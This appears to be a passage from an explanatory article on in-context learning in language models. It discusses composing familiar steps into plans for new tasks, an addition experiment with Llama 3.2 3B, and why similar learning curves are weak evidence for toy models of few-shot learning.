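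A model that recognises only tasks from its training can't select an entirely new one, but it may be able to carry out a plan made of familiar steps. According to the theory, the total error is then at most the sum of the errors at each step. For example, a model that can add six-digit numbers could add 3,456,789 and 1,234,567 by splitting off the last digits. It would compute 345,678 + 123,456 = 469,134 and 9 + 7 = 16, multiply the first result by 10, and add the second to get 4,691,356.

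Tong and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit addition and gave it two kinds of plan for seven-digit addition. With a plan made of familiar operations, the probability of the correct output stayed fairly steady from step to step. With a plan that itself required seven-digit additions, the probability fluctuated, and the model did worse than when it answered directly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model had received 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the first plan and none for seven-digit addition. The comparison therefore shows that an unreliable step can make a plan fail, but not how much the choice of plan matters when training is equal. The model was also given its plans, whereas a language model facing a new task usually has to find one.

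An experimenter could add composed tasks to a function class by training a network on several simple functions and then testing it on chains of them, such as a linear map followed by clamping. The chains would be left out of training so that the composed tasks are new to the network.

### Why a matching curve is weak evidence

Researchers often support a toy model by pointing out that it improves with more examples, as language models do. This similarity is weak evidence, because nearly every account of in-context learning implies that more examples help. Rescaling can also make curves of performance against number of examples look alike, as the polynomial experiments showed.

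Take two simple accounts of a model that has to choose between two labels. In one, the model has stored two possible tasks, and each example doubles the odds in favour of the right one. In the other, it has stored no tasks and estimates the probability of a label by counting, with one added to each count as in the Markov chain example. If the examples always show the same label for the item in question, the probability of the right answer, in percent, rises like this:

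| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a stored task | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 | 94 |
| Counting | 50 | 67 | 75 | 80 | 83 |

With 100 test prompts, a measured accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the curves are hard to tell apart with three or fewer examples. They would be even harder to tell apart if the experimenter could adjust how much evidence each example carries. The two models are easy to tell apart with a label that fits neither stored task, because the counting model learns it as quickly as any other label, while the model with two stored tasks never outputs it.

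A result supports a toy model only to the extent that it would be less likely if the toy were wrong. Suppose someone thinks a toy has a 50% chance of being right. Seeing a rising curve that has a 95% chance of appearing if the toy is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong raises their confidence to only 51%. A result with chances of 80% and 10% raises it to 89%, even though it was less likely than the curve if the toy is right. The results on Dong and colleagues' two-way tasks are closer to the second case, because most people would have expected a vector that works in each direction separately to work on the mixture too.

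A strong test starts with a prediction that rival explanations contradict, made before anyone measures the language model. The test is even stronger if the experimenter can remove the ingredient that causes the effect from the toy model, show that the effect disappears, and then make the same change to a language model. Şahin and colleagues came close to this when they suppressed copying during training and found that few-shot learning largely survived, which training curves alone could not have shown.
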